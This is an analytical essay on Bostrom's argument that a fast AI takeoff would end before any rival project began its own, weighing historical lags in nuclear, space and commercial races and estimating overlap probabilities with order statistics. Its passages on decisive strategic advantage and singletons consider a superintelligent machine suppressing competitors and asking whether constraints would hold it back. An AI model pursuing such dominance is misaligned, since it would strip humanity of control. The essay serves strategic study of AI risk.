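# The argument that a fast AI takeoff would finish before any rival project could begin its own

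## What does the argument claim?

An AI takeoff is the period in which an artificial intelligence system goes from roughly the ability of one person to an ability far beyond that of all humanity combined. No one has observed one, and people who study the prospect disagree about whether it would take days or decades. The length matters for politics because several companies and governments may be working towards such a system at the same time. They could go through a takeoff side by side if it lasted decades, but if it took a week, whoever started first may well finish before anyone else had started.

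Chapter 5 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) opens by asking whether there will be one superintelligent power or many. Bostrom offers a "first-cut analysis" that compares how long a takeoff lasts with how far apart rival projects usually run. (A project here is any group building the technology, from a government programme to a few people.) In past technology races, the runner-up has tended to arrive months or years after the winner. A takeoff of a few days would fit easily inside that gap, so the first project would probably finish its takeoff before the next one began.

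### Where a takeoff starts and ends

The definitions come from the previous chapter, where Bostrom graphs the capability of the most advanced AI system over time and marks some levels on it. The human baseline is the intellectual capability of a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids of a developed country, roughly that of an office worker with a computer and a search engine, for example. A takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches that person in all intellectual areas, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else is still far below the baseline. Bostrom fixes the baseline at its 2014 level, even if people later become more capable.

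Bostrom marks a higher point at which a system equals the combined intellectual capability of everyone alive, again as of 2014. The takeoff ends above that, at strong superintelligence, a level vastly greater than humanity's combined intellect. A system at that level would easily beat every scientist, engineer, general and trader on Earth cooperating perfectly on one problem. Bostrom gives no figure for "vastly", so it is somewhat unclear where the takeoff ends.

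Somewhere on the way up there may be a crossover, the point after which most of the system's further improvement comes from the system itself. Bostrom writes this as an inequality between amounts of "optimization power", his term for design effort weighted by its quality:

O(system) > O(project) + O(world)

The left side is the effort the system puts into improving itself. The right side is the effort of the people running the project plus whatever useful work the rest of the world contributes. If a laboratory's engineers and outside researchers supply nine tenths of the useful design work this year and the system supplies one tenth, the crossover has not happened yet. It happens when the system's share passes half. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that there may be no sharp crossover, only a period in which the system overtakes its human developers at one design task after another. The first-cut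 argument does not directly use the crossover, but the crossover matters because Bostrom expects progress to speed up sharply after it, which would shorten the takeoff.

Takeoff length, T from here on, is the calendar time between the human baseline and strong superintelligence. Other writers use different endpoints. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, measure from near human level to when AI far exceeds us in almost all areas, or alternatively to when AI does almost all economically productive work. Those dates could be far apart, since a machine might outthink everyone long before anyone has installed it in every warehouse and hospital. Someone who expects five years to an automated economy may therefore agree with someone who expects five months to strong superintelligence.

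### The premises

The other quantity is the lag, L, which is the calendar time between the first project (the leader) reaching a milestone and the nearest follower reaching it. The United States had a fission bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union had one in 1949, a lag that Bostrom puts at about 49 months. If L is shorter than T, the follower starts its takeoff before the leader finishes its own.

Bostrom does not number his premises, but the reasoning comes apart into four:

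1. An AI takeoff lasts for a time T.
2. When comparable projects pursue the same strategically important technology, the lag between the leader and the nearest follower is usually L.
3. L is longer than T.
4. The lag at the start of an AI takeoff will resemble those past lags.

Therefore the leader's takeoff ends before the follower's takeoff begins.

The argument compares the time the leader takes to finish its takeoff, T, with the time until the follower starts its own, L, both counted from when the leader reaches the human baseline. The conclusion follows by arithmetic if T is less than L. With a takeoff of one week and a lag of six months, the leader finishes about 25 weeks before the follower starts. With a takeoff of one year and the same lag, the follower starts halfway through the leader's takeoff and the conclusion fails. The comparison doesn't depend on what happens during the takeoff,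 and it would apply to any process with a start and a finish.

The difficulty lies in the numbers and in whether they carry over. On T, the duration of the takeoff, Bostrom argues in chapter 4 that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, though he does not rule out a slow one. Much of the disagreement is about this claim. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Katja Grace (2014) says that few people believe a single AI project will get to dictate the future, often because they doubt that one project could become more capable than the whole world in less than a month. They can accept the claims about historical lags and still reject the conclusion.

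Bostrom estimates that the lag, L, is typically a few months to a few years, based mostly on Cold War races in nuclear weapons and rockets. A typical lag of two years is compatible with an occasional lag of two weeks, so the premises can make overlapping takeoffs improbable but cannot rule them out. Bostrom claims only that, if the takeoff is fast, two independent projects are "unlikely" to take off at once and the first would almost certainly finish alone.

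The fourth premise relies on past lags between finished achievements, such as one country testing a bomb and another testing one later. The argument needs a lag between starting points, the moments when each project's system reaches the human baseline and its takeoff begins. The comparison is still fair, because building a machine with the general ability of an adult would itself be an achievement that one project reaches before another. But it assumes that human-level AI would spread between rivals at roughly the speed of bombs and missiles. One could reasonably doubt this, because a follower in AI might need only a copy of some files, rather than the reactors and enrichment plants that a bomb programme needs.

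Bostrom allows that globalization and better surveillance may shorten the lags between projects, but he expects the average lag to stay above some minimum unless projects deliberately coordinate. Some teams will have better staff or leadership, or will stumble on a better idea. If two projects have taken different approaches and one works better, the rival may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. This is also why the word "independent" matters in his statement of the argument. Two groups running the same code, whether shared or stolen, are hardly independent in the sense he needs.

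### Fast, moderate and slow

Bostrom applies the comparison to three sizes of takeoff, and his boundaries between them move slightly from one chapter to the next.

| Takeoff | Length in chapter 4 | Length in chapter 5 | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | minutes, hours or days | hours, days or weeks | almost certainly no overlap |
| Moderate | months or years | not restated | overlap or no overlap |
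| Slow | decades or centuries | many years or decades | several takeoffs at once are plausible |

The mismatch probably arises because Bostrom sorts takeoffs differently in the two chapters. In chapter 4 he sorts them by how much people could do about them while they were happening. A fast takeoff leaves scarcely any time to deliberate, so humanity depends on preparations already in place, while a slow one would give nations time to negotiate treaties and train new experts. In chapter 5 he sorts them by whether a rival could be in the middle of its own takeoff at the same time. A takeoff lasting weeks fits none of the categories in chapter 4 but counts as fast in chapter 5.

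Bostrom is almost certain that a fast takeoff would finish before any rival project began its own, but his argument supports this better for takeoffs lasting days than for takeoffs lasting weeks. The shortest lag between projects among his historical examples is about one month. A five-day takeoff would leave the leader about 25 days of margin. A three-week takeoff would leave only about nine, so a small error in the estimated lag or the estimated length of the takeoff could mean that the two projects overlap.

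The moderate case can go either way because T and L then fall in the same range. A two-month takeoff is moderate by the chapter 4 scheme. It would finish before any rival began if the lag were four years, like the one between the first two fission bombs, but would overlap with a rival's takeoff for a month if the lag were one month. It is safer to compare T with L directly and treat the three labels as shorthand.

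### From finishing first to ruling the world

People often take the argument to conclude that one AI project will take over the world. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) says he has several times heard people claim that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky envisioned a single project going through an intelligence explosion on its own and gaining a decisive strategic advantage as a result. These people usually added that this was unrealistic. Their summary makes three claims, about timing, relative capability and power, and the four premises support some of these claims better than others.

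On timing, the argument claims that the leading project finishes its takeoff before any other project starts one. The premises directly support this claim, with whatever probability one gives to the lead (L) being longer than the takeoff (T).

The argument claims that a large gap in capability opens between the leader's system and the follower's. If the two takeoffs do not overlap, this follows from the definitions, at least for a moment, because on the day the leader finishes, its system surpasses all of humanity combined while the follower's has yet to match one adult. The premises do not settle how long the gap lasts. If nobody interferes and the follower's takeoff takes as long as the leader's did, the follower reaches strong superintelligence exactly L after the leader, which on Bostrom's historical figures means a few months to a few years. The gap stays large after that only if the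 leader keeps improving quickly or stops the follower from completing its takeoff, and either one is a further premise.

One project can gain a large lead even if its takeoff overlaps with a rival's. Bostrom blurs this a little when he first describes the slow case. He infers that if several projects take off together, then "plausibly" none of them will have an overwhelming lead at any time. A few pages later he says that the analysis "needs a further step", because a leader that accelerates late in its takeoff could pull far ahead of a follower that is already in its own. Kokotajlo's title makes a similar point. If a soft takeoff can still produce a decisive advantage, then refuting the fast case does not refute the worry about power.

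The argument's claim about power needs the most support. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. His nearest historical example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. He says only that it "may have had" a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to achieve one, so even this example is uncertain. It is still useful because it separates being ahead in one technology from being able to defeat everyone else. Whether the American nuclear monopoly was enough to dominate the world depends on how many bombs there were, whether the bombers would have reached their targets, and what the Soviet army would have done next.

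Katja Grace points out that an AI system could outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies of it. A company that sells its AI to thousands of customers spreads it widely without gaining power to rule, and she calls this the usual outcome for new technologies. A capability gap becomes a strategic advantage only if the capability stays under one party's control.

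It also has to be big enough to make up for the leader's size. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Katja Grace's guide, estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Grace also quotes, has a related doubt, because in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture make a huge difference over another. A system that had reached strong superintelligence might supply Christiano's factor of 10,000 almost by definition, and in the discussion under the guide Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. He is mainly sceptical that T could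 be that short. The definition doesn't settle how quickly superior thinking turns into factories, weapons and money, or whether it does so before the follower arrives or the authorities intervene.

The holder of a decisive advantage may choose not to use it. If the holder does use it to suppress all competitors, Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a term he had introduced years earlier for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. Today's world of separate states does not, because no authority above them can overrule the strongest. A singleton could also form without a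 technology race, for instance if a catastrophic war persuaded governments to unite.

The American nuclear monopoly shows that even a large advantage may not lead to a singleton. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, favoured threatening or launching a first strike while only one side had the bomb. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch plan, under which it would have given up its monopoly and placed nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan, the United States did not attack, and by 1949 there were two nuclear powers. Bostrom lists several things that might hold back a human organization in that position, including uncertainty, coordination problems and the drawbacks of a takeover, and asks whether they would restrain a superintelligent machine as much.

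## How long have the gaps between rival projects been?

The range of a few months to a few years comes mainly from six Cold War technologies. For each one, Bostrom lists the year in which up to ten countries first had it and calculates the gap in months between the first two. These were always the United States and the Soviet Union, though not always in that order. The last column below gives the gap using another reasonable milestone for the same technology.

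| Technology | Leader | Follower | Bostrom's lag | Lag by another milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | none obvious |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | none obvious |
| Human launch | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 1 month | 10 months |
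| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | 15 months, with the Soviet Union first |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | about 60 months |

The mean of Bostrom's six lags is 25.7 months and the median is 20, but neither is close to any of the actual lags. Three are four months or less, and the other three are three years or more. A one-year takeoff would fall between the two groups, so whether it finished before a rival's began would largely depend on which group AI belongs to, and the average would be little help in predicting it.

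### What counts as the same achievement

Bostrom concedes in a note that the gaps are "often somewhat arbitrary", because they depend on what counts as an equivalent capability. He leaves radar out of the list because he found exact figures in months hard to find, though at least two countries used it within a couple of years of its introduction.

The gap between rival projects is most certain for the fission bomb. The United States tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a very similar one in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, just over four years later.

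The lag for the fusion bomb is much less clear. The device that the United States tested in November 1952 weighed about 80 tons and needed its own refrigeration plant, so no aircraft could have carried it. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that an aircraft could carry, but most of its energy came from fission. Bostrom's list gives 1953 as the Soviet date, which would make the lag about nine months. The 36 months he reports fits a later Soviet test, in November 1955, which he describes in a note as the first "true" fusion bomb. Nine months is probably too short, since counting the 1953 test applies a looser standard to the Soviet Union than to the United States. The United States had tested a device with some fusion in May 1951, and if any fusion is enough, the lag is 27 months.

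The gap in human spaceflight depends on whether a suborbital flight counts. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961. Alan Shepard made a suborbital flight on 5 May, but no American reached orbit until John Glenn did in February 1962, ten months after Gagarin. If Shepard's flight counts, the gap was 23 days, which Bostrom rounds up to a month. A three-week takeoff would then finish with only two days to spare, rather than the nine days calculated from a 30-day month.

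For intercontinental missiles, even which country came first depends on the milestone. Bostrom uses the first deployment of a missile with a range above 5,000 km, which puts the American Atlas first, in 1959, and the Soviet R-7 about four months later. But the Soviet Union led by 15 months in test flights. The R-7 flew an intercontinental distance in August 1957, and the Atlas did not fly its full range until November 1958.

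The other two lags are more reliable. Sputnik reached orbit on 4 October 1957 and the first American satellite on 31 January 1958, although the American one weighed about a sixth as much. The United States began flight tests of missiles with separately aimed warheads in 1968 and the Soviet Union in 1973, the same five-year gap as between their deployments.

With the alternative milestones wherever the table has them, the six lags become 4, 9, 10, 15, 49 and 60 months. The mean hardly changes, at 24.5 months, but the median drops to 12.5, the shortest lag rises from one month to four, and some lags now fall in the middle range that was empty. There is no special reason to prefer this set to Bostrom's, but it shows that the two clusters depend partly on his choice of milestones. With either set, the lags range from months to years.

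The human baseline for AI would raise the same difficulty, perhaps in a worse form. A bomb test happens on a specific date, but an AI system may reach the baseline in mathematics years before it does in managing a household budget, and a rival's system may reach it in a different order. Two projects could then both claim to have started first, much as both superpowers could with missiles.

### Six races or fewer

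The six cases are also not fully independent. The R-7 was the Soviet intercontinental missile, it launched Sputnik, and a version of it carried Gagarin. A version of the American Atlas missile carried Glenn. The three short lags in Bostrom's list therefore come from nearly a single contest in rocketry, in which the two countries stayed close for about four years. One could reasonably count them as one observation of a close race rather than three.

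All six gaps also depended on there being a second superpower, because a short lag requires two rivals with roughly equal means that both badly want the same thing. Bostrom is right to measure the gap to the nearest follower, since the argument needs only that one, but his list shows that the other followers were much further behind. Without the Soviet Union, the next country to test a fission bomb would have been Britain in 1952, seven years after the United States. Without the United States, the next country after the Soviet Union to put a person in space would have been China, 42 years later.

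### Why the Soviet bomb took four years

Physicists in different places had the basic idea behind the fission bomb almost at once, so access to the idea explains little of the 49 months between the first two bombs. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) recounts that the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei can split, and published almost immediately. Only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years. Once the news of fission was out, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all independently realised within about a week that one was possible. Joliot-Curie's team published in *Nature* in spring 1939, and by the end of April the *New York Times* had carried an article on the possibility of large fission explosions.

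Money and factories took much longer to obtain. Separating the rare isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium took about 60 percent of the American budget, according to Ord. For the main separation method, 89 percent of the cost went on building the plant and the rest on running it. The American project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them builders and plant operators. In 1943, the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

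The Soviet Union set up an official nuclear programme in 1939 but gave it much lower priority when Germany invaded in 1941. Stalin gave it full priority only after Hiroshima, in August 1945, and the first Soviet test came four years later. The Americans wasted three years on a badly run committee with few resources, then took about three more to build a bomb once they were serious. So roughly three years of the four-year lag came from a later start, and only about one from slower work in a country wrecked by war.

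Spying shortened that last gap. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed the Soviet Union a description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. The time this saved is hard to estimate, because the Soviets still had to produce the plutonium. Their programme was short of uranium, and its head, Igor Kurchatov, thought that ore and metal captured in Germany had brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year. If the spying saved one or two years, the gap would have been five or six years without it.

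Bostrom says that the second project benefited from espionage or public information in many of his cases, so the lags he reports already reflect a good deal of copying. They do not reflect theft of the finished product. A spy at Los Alamos could carry out drawings but not a bomb, whereas it might be possible to steal a finished AI.

The lack of a key idea did sometimes delay a project. According to Ord, the American programme spent two years on bomb designs using slow neutrons, which would have fizzled. The British had realised that a bomb needed fast neutrons and sent a report of their results, but Lyman Briggs, the head of the American committee, filed it away and never showed it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, flew across the Atlantic to find out why nobody had replied. This illustrates why Bostrom expects some minimum lag between independent projects, since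 the American team lost time even though a friendly rival had sent it the answer.

### A lag with no factory behind it

Mathematical inventions are perhaps a closer comparison to AI, as Bostrom says, because they need no new physical infrastructure. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secrets over a line that anyone can tap. Academics published its two central ideas, a way for strangers to agree on a shared key in 1976 and the RSA encryption scheme in 1978. It later emerged that cryptographers working for the British government had already found both. Clifford Cocks found a version of RSA in 1973, about five years before it was published, and Malcolm Williamson found the key exchange method in 1974, about two years before.

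Those are long gaps for work that one person can do with a pencil. But the race was an unusual one, because the academics did not know that anyone was ahead of them and the British made little use of their lead. The physicists of 1939 were also working with ideas, and the gaps between them were about a week. They had all learned of a new and very surprising public result, and the next step was fairly obvious to a good physicist. AI researchers who all read the same papers may be more like the physicists than the cryptographers, at least while the laboratories keep publishing.

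### Whether lags have shrunk

Bostrom also gives much older examples to support his claim that the gaps between leaders and their nearest followers have narrowed over history. China may have begun producing silk around 3000 BC. It put to death anyone who revealed the method, and kept its monopoly until about AD 300, when a Japanese expedition is supposed to have captured silkworm eggs and four young Chinese women who knew the craft. Byzantium followed in 522. Bostrom admits that the kidnapping story may be too good to be true, and he cites a genetic study that dates the domestication of the silkworm to about 4,100 years ago. If that date is right, the monopoly lasted about 2,400 years instead of 3,300.

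Porcelain is a weaker example. Chinese potters were making it by about AD 600, and Europeans learned how only in the eighteenth century, over 1,100 years later. But potters in Korea and Japan made porcelain before Europeans did, so the gap between China and its nearest follower was shorter.

Other examples in the same passage measure how long something took to spread around the world, not the gap between rival projects. Agriculture took thousands of years, the Industrial Revolution hundreds, and information technology decades. Bostrom adds, not very seriously, that the video game *Dance Dance Revolution* spread from Japan to Europe and North America in a year. But its own maker sold it there, so no rival had to work out how to build one.

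The lags within the Cold War list also do not narrow over time. In date order, they are 49, 36, 4, 4, 1 and 60 months, and the most recent is the longest. Any trend would take a larger sample to see.

The best evidence on the length of these gaps comes from commerce. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-mover advantage and the speed of competitive entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between the first sale of 46 major product innovations in the United States and the entry of competitors. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute most of the fall to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage, and some of it to larger markets.

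### What happens between firms

A later study covered far more products and found shorter lags. Poletti, Engelland and Ling, in *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times*, went through every new-product announcement in the *Wall Street Journal* from 1985 to 2004. They included a product only if three researchers agreed that it was new to the world, then searched newspapers, databases and trade journals for the first imitation. Of the 630 products in the sample, 423 attracted a rival. The rival came after 321 days on average, falling from 377 days in 1985 to 171 in 2004.

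Part of the difference from Agarwal and Gort comes from the samples. Agarwal and Gort chose products that had turned out to matter, and used an annual trade directory, so they could date an entry only to the nearest year. The newspaper sample contains many soaps, cosmetics and groceries, which are easier to copy than a jet engine. Poletti and colleagues also excluded medicines, cars and any product that the public had been expecting. These exclusions make the dates cleaner, but they remove the open races that most resemble a contest between superpowers.

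The decline in the newspaper sample deserves some caution too. If the search for imitators stopped at the end of 2004, a product announced in June 2004 could appear in the data only with a lag of less than seven months, and the sample would have missed slower rivals. Poletti and colleagues say that their rate of decline, 0.031 a year, agrees with Agarwal and Gort's 0.0293, but the two numbers seem to be in different units. Poletti and colleagues' figure is in years, so the lag shortens by about 11 days every year. If Agarwal and Gort's figure were also in years, the lag would have fallen by only about three years in a century, but it actually fell by nearly thirty. Their figure makes sense as a percentage, since a lag that shrinks by 2.9 percent a year goes from 33 years to 3.4 in a little under eighty years.

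Even so, the shortest lag among the 423 pairs, which included detergents, was 91 days. This supports Bostrom's view that lags have a minimum length, at least for products whose makers are not all racing towards a target they can see in advance.

Poletti and colleagues also describe a case from software. Bostrom wanted software examples but found them hard to give, because firms release software in instalments and rival programs rarely do quite the same things. VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet for personal computers, came out in May 1979. SuperCalc followed nine months later, and Microsoft's Multiplan came out 30 months after VisiCalc. Lotus 1-2-3, which combined a spreadsheet with graphics and a database, arrived 44 months after VisiCalc and soon overtook it. The lag to the nearest follower was therefore nine months, but VisiCalc lost its lead to a later program that was not quite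 the same product.

Lags exist partly because rivals take time to find out what the leader is doing. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield reported on how fast such information leaked out of 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months, and the detailed workings of a new product or process leaked within about a year. Rivals that knew how something worked still had to build it. Competitors took 3.4 years to enter a market in roughly the same period, which suggests that learning the secret was the shorter part of catching up, though the samples are too different for exact subtraction.

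Citations suggest that knowledge spreads more slowly. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures how quickly research spread through the American economy, using the most common delay between a piece of work and later work that cites it. Between firms, that delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These figures are for typical users and include the time taken to write and publish the citing work, so the quickest rival presumably learned much sooner.

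Medicine is the most instructive commercial case because there are records of when each competing drug company started. *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes* covers 43 classes of drugs, each a group of medicines that work in the same way. Regulators approved the second drug in a class a median of 2.7 years after the first, but most of the later drugs were already in clinical trials when the first was approved. For classes that opened between 2005 and 2011, RAPS, a professional society for drug regulation, reports that 90 percent of the later drugs had entered the first phase of trials when the first drug was approved, and 57 percent had entered the third and last. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials noted in *Tufts CSDD says drug companies are in competitive development races* that the drug that finished first had often started later than its rivals.

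This doesn't contradict Bostrom's arithmetic. Clinical trials take many years, and projects should overlap when the process takes longer than the lag between them. In medicine, the rival had usually completed most of the process already, although a 2.7-year lead could suggest that it had not begun.

### Which lags to carry over to AI

The historical lags all have features that an AI race may lack. Ord warns that national programmes competing on the brink of total war are an uncertain guide to technologies that companies and open academic groups may develop in peacetime. Governments paid for all six of Bostrom's races, and could keep paying when a private firm would have given up. Katja Grace listed the size and causes of the gaps between modern software projects as questions for further research, and the few spreadsheet examples do not answer them.

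The delay caused by building the bomb's heavy industrial plant would apply only partly to AI. If building a human-level system takes enormous data centres, a rival that has not yet built them will be years behind, much as the Soviet Union was in 1945. Between two projects that already have them, any gap would come from differences in ideas, staff and luck.

Historical gaps are also a poor guide to a fast takeoff because many followers were responding to the leader's success. Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked and persuaded Stalin to pay for one. Bostrom mentions this effect, noting that a demonstration encourages others to try and that the fear of falling behind hurries them along. The 49 months between the American and Soviet bombs were therefore largely a response time, and a similar response would come far too late in a takeoff that lasts a week. The outcome would instead depend on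 how close the follower already was when the leader reached the human baseline. A follower that had barely begun would have no chance, while one that had been level until then might be days behind.

The space races are the better guide to that situation, because both sides were nearly ready before either had finished. They also had the shortest lags. On 24 March 1961 the Americans launched one more unmanned test of Shepard's rocket. If Shepard had been aboard, he would have beaten Gagarin into space by 19 days. A project with a 19-day lead could finish a one-week takeoff before its rival began, but not a month-long one.

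## How does the conclusion depend on takeoff length and the number of rivals?

Nobody can know in advance how far ahead the leader will be, so the argument works better as a claim about probability. The leader finishes before the follower starts whenever the lag L is longer than the takeoff length T:

chance of no overlap = P(L > T)

Bostrom describes the chance of two projects going through a takeoff together only in words, such as "highly unlikely" for a fast takeoff. We can estimate it roughly from his six Cold War lags if we assume for now that AI projects will be about as far apart in time as the superpowers were.

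### Six lags and a curve

The simplest method is to count the lags that are longer than the takeoff. All six are longer than two weeks, so a two-week takeoff would have fitted within any of them. Five are longer than three months, and three are longer than six months. Those three are also longer than two years, but none is longer than five years.

| Takeoff length | Bostrom's lags longer than this | Lags by other milestones longer than this | Exponential curve |
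|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 99% |
| 3 months | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 89% |
| 6 months | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 79% |
| 1 year | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 63% |
| 2 years | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 39% |
| 3 years | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 25% |
| 5 years | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 10% |

A lag exactly as long as the takeoff counts here as not longer. The third column uses the alternative milestones for the same technologies.

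All six races on Bostrom's list avoided a lag of under two weeks, but six cases are limited evidence that such lags are rare. If one race in ten ended with a lag that short, six independent races would all avoid one 53 percent of the time (0.9^6). Even if the rate were 39 percent, they would all avoid one about 5 percent of the time. The six cases were also not fully independent, which weakens the evidence further. The list therefore supports "almost certainly" only with an added assumption about how lags are distributed.

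The last column does this with an exponential distribution whose mean is 25.7 months, the average of Bostrom's lags:

P(L > T) = e^(−T/25.7), with T in months

This assumes that a follower that has not yet started has the same chance of starting in every month after the leader does, about 3.8 percent. Short lags are then the most common, but some are very long. The curve is only an illustration, but it is fixed by one number, and its median of 18 months is close to the 20-month median of the six lags. It also gives estimates between four months and three years, where none of the six lags fall. A count stays at three out of six throughout that range, which implausibly implies that a two-year takeoff is no more likely to overlap than a six-month one.

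The six lags also give only a rough estimate of the mean. If lags are exponentially distributed, six of them averaging 25.7 months give a 90 percent confidence interval for the true mean of about 15 to 59 months. Across that range, the chance of no overlap runs from 44 to 82 percent for a one-year takeoff, but only from 98 to just over 99 percent for a one-week takeoff.

The exponential curve may allow too many very short lags, judging by a larger sample. Poletti and colleagues found an average lag of 321 days among 423 imitators. An exponential curve with that average would put about 104 of them within 91 days, but none came sooner than that. But rivals who are already racing could well be quicker.

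### What more rivals do to the gap

With more projects in the race, someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. In an endnote, Bostrom supposes that lags follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). He presumably means finishing times, which he mentions later in the note, because the lag between a leader and a follower can't be negative. He says that with a vast number of projects, the first two would probably finish close together, but the expected gap between them shrinks "very slowly" as the number of projects grows.

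Harter (1961) credits Irwin with publishing formulas in 1925 for the average difference between individuals at any two ranks in a group. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives an exact integral for the average position of any rank, and the difference between the first two positions is the expected gap. If s is the standard deviation of the finishing times, a measure of their spread, the expected gap between the first two finishers is 1.13s with two projects, 0.67s with five, 0.54s with ten and 0.36s with a hundred.

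We can estimate s from the Cold War lags. Each of those races had two serious contestants, so the expected gap of 1.13s should equal 25.7 months, which makes s about 23 months. With five equally good projects, the expected gap between the first two would then be about 15 months, and with a hundred it would be about eight. Going from two projects to a hundred cuts the gap by about two thirds, so Bostrom is right that it shrinks slowly.

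The gap between the first and second projects shrinks slowly as rivals are added, because the winner of a large field is an extreme outlier. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* lists values that imply the first of a hundred projects finishes about 2.5 standard deviations ahead of the average, or nearly five years here. Few projects finish that early, so the runner-up is usually some way behind even when there are many rivals.

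This depends heavily on the bell curve. Kreider (2026), in *A Spacing Estimator*, a paper on statistics that has nothing to do with AI, works out the expected gap between neighbours for several other distributions. If finishing times are exponential, the expected gap between the first two of n projects is the two-project gap divided by n − 1. If they are uniform, meaning that every date within some window is equally likely, it is the width of the window divided by n + 1. The logistic distribution resembles the bell curve but produces more extreme results, and its gap never falls below half the two-project value however many projects join. Setting every distribution to the same 25.7 months for two projects gives these expected gaps in months:

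| Projects | Logistic | Normal | Uniform | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 14.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 13.0 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The four columns start at the same value, but with a hundred projects they range from over a year to about eight days. They diverge because each assumes a different spread of early finishing times. Early finishers are rare under the bell curve, but under the exponential the earliest dates are also the most likely, so extra projects tend to finish soon after the winner.

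The average gap is not quite what the argument needs, since it needs the chance that the gap is longer than T. For n equally good projects that chance is

P(L > T) = n ∫ f(t) [1 − F(t + T)]^(n−1) dt

Here f(t) is the probability density of finishing at time t, and F(t + T) is the chance that a given project has finished by t + T. For each possible date t, the formula multiplies the chance that one project finishes then by the chance that the other n − 1 all finish more than T later. It also multiplies by n because any of the projects could finish first.

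For a one-year takeoff and two projects, the formula gives a 71 percent chance of no overlap if finishing times are normally distributed and 63 percent if they are exponentially distributed. With five projects, the chances fall to 50 and 15 percent. The distribution matters more with five projects than with two, so knowing the number of rivals is not enough to estimate the chance of overlap.

Which curve suits AI depends on what the last stretch of work is like. The finishing time of a long programme with many steps tends towards a bell curve, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The fission bomb, with its separation plants and reactors, seems a fair example. The exponential fits better if all the teams have finished the routine work and need one missing idea, which any of them might find in any month. An AI race could easily have a long routine phase followed by a short search for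 the last idea. The gap would then depend mostly on the search, and five rivals would be much closer together than the bell curve implies.

The conclusion also depends on how many rivals are serious. Bostrom doubts that there will be a vast number of well-resourced projects. There might be more if people could pursue many different approaches, but he thinks many of those would probably be dead ends. He contrasts T-shirts, which any number of one-person projects design, with graphics cards, where two firms had nearly the whole market in 2014. Weak projects add little competition. In the exponential case, a leader might have four followers, each only a tenth as likely as the leader to finish in any given month. Together they amount to four tenths of one equal rival. If the leader wins, the expected wait for the next project is 64 months, compared with 6.4 months for four equal followers.

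### Rivals that speed up or slow down together

All of this assumes that the projects' finishing times are independent. But something that delays one project, such as a chip shortage, may also delay the others. The correlation ρ measures this dependence, and ranges from 0 when the finishing times are independent to 1 when the projects all finish together.

Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get the correlated results from the independent ones when every pair of projects has the same correlation. One can see why by splitting each finishing time into two parts, as in *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution* (2019), a paper on statistical testing. One part is common to every project and the other is private to each. The common part makes everyone early or late by the same amount, so it cancels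 when one subtracts the leader's date from the follower's. Only the private parts affect the gap, and their standard deviation is s√(1 − ρ). So for any number of projects:

gap with correlation = gap without correlation × √(1 − ρ)

Because of the square root, a moderate correlation shrinks the expected gap only a little. Among five projects, the gap falls from 15 months to 11 at ρ = 0.5, to just under five months at 0.9, and to a month and a half at 0.99. For five projects with normally distributed finishing times, a correlation of 0.9 also lowers the chance of no overlap from 50 percent to 6 percent if takeoff lasts a year, but only from 99 to 96 percent if it lasts a week.

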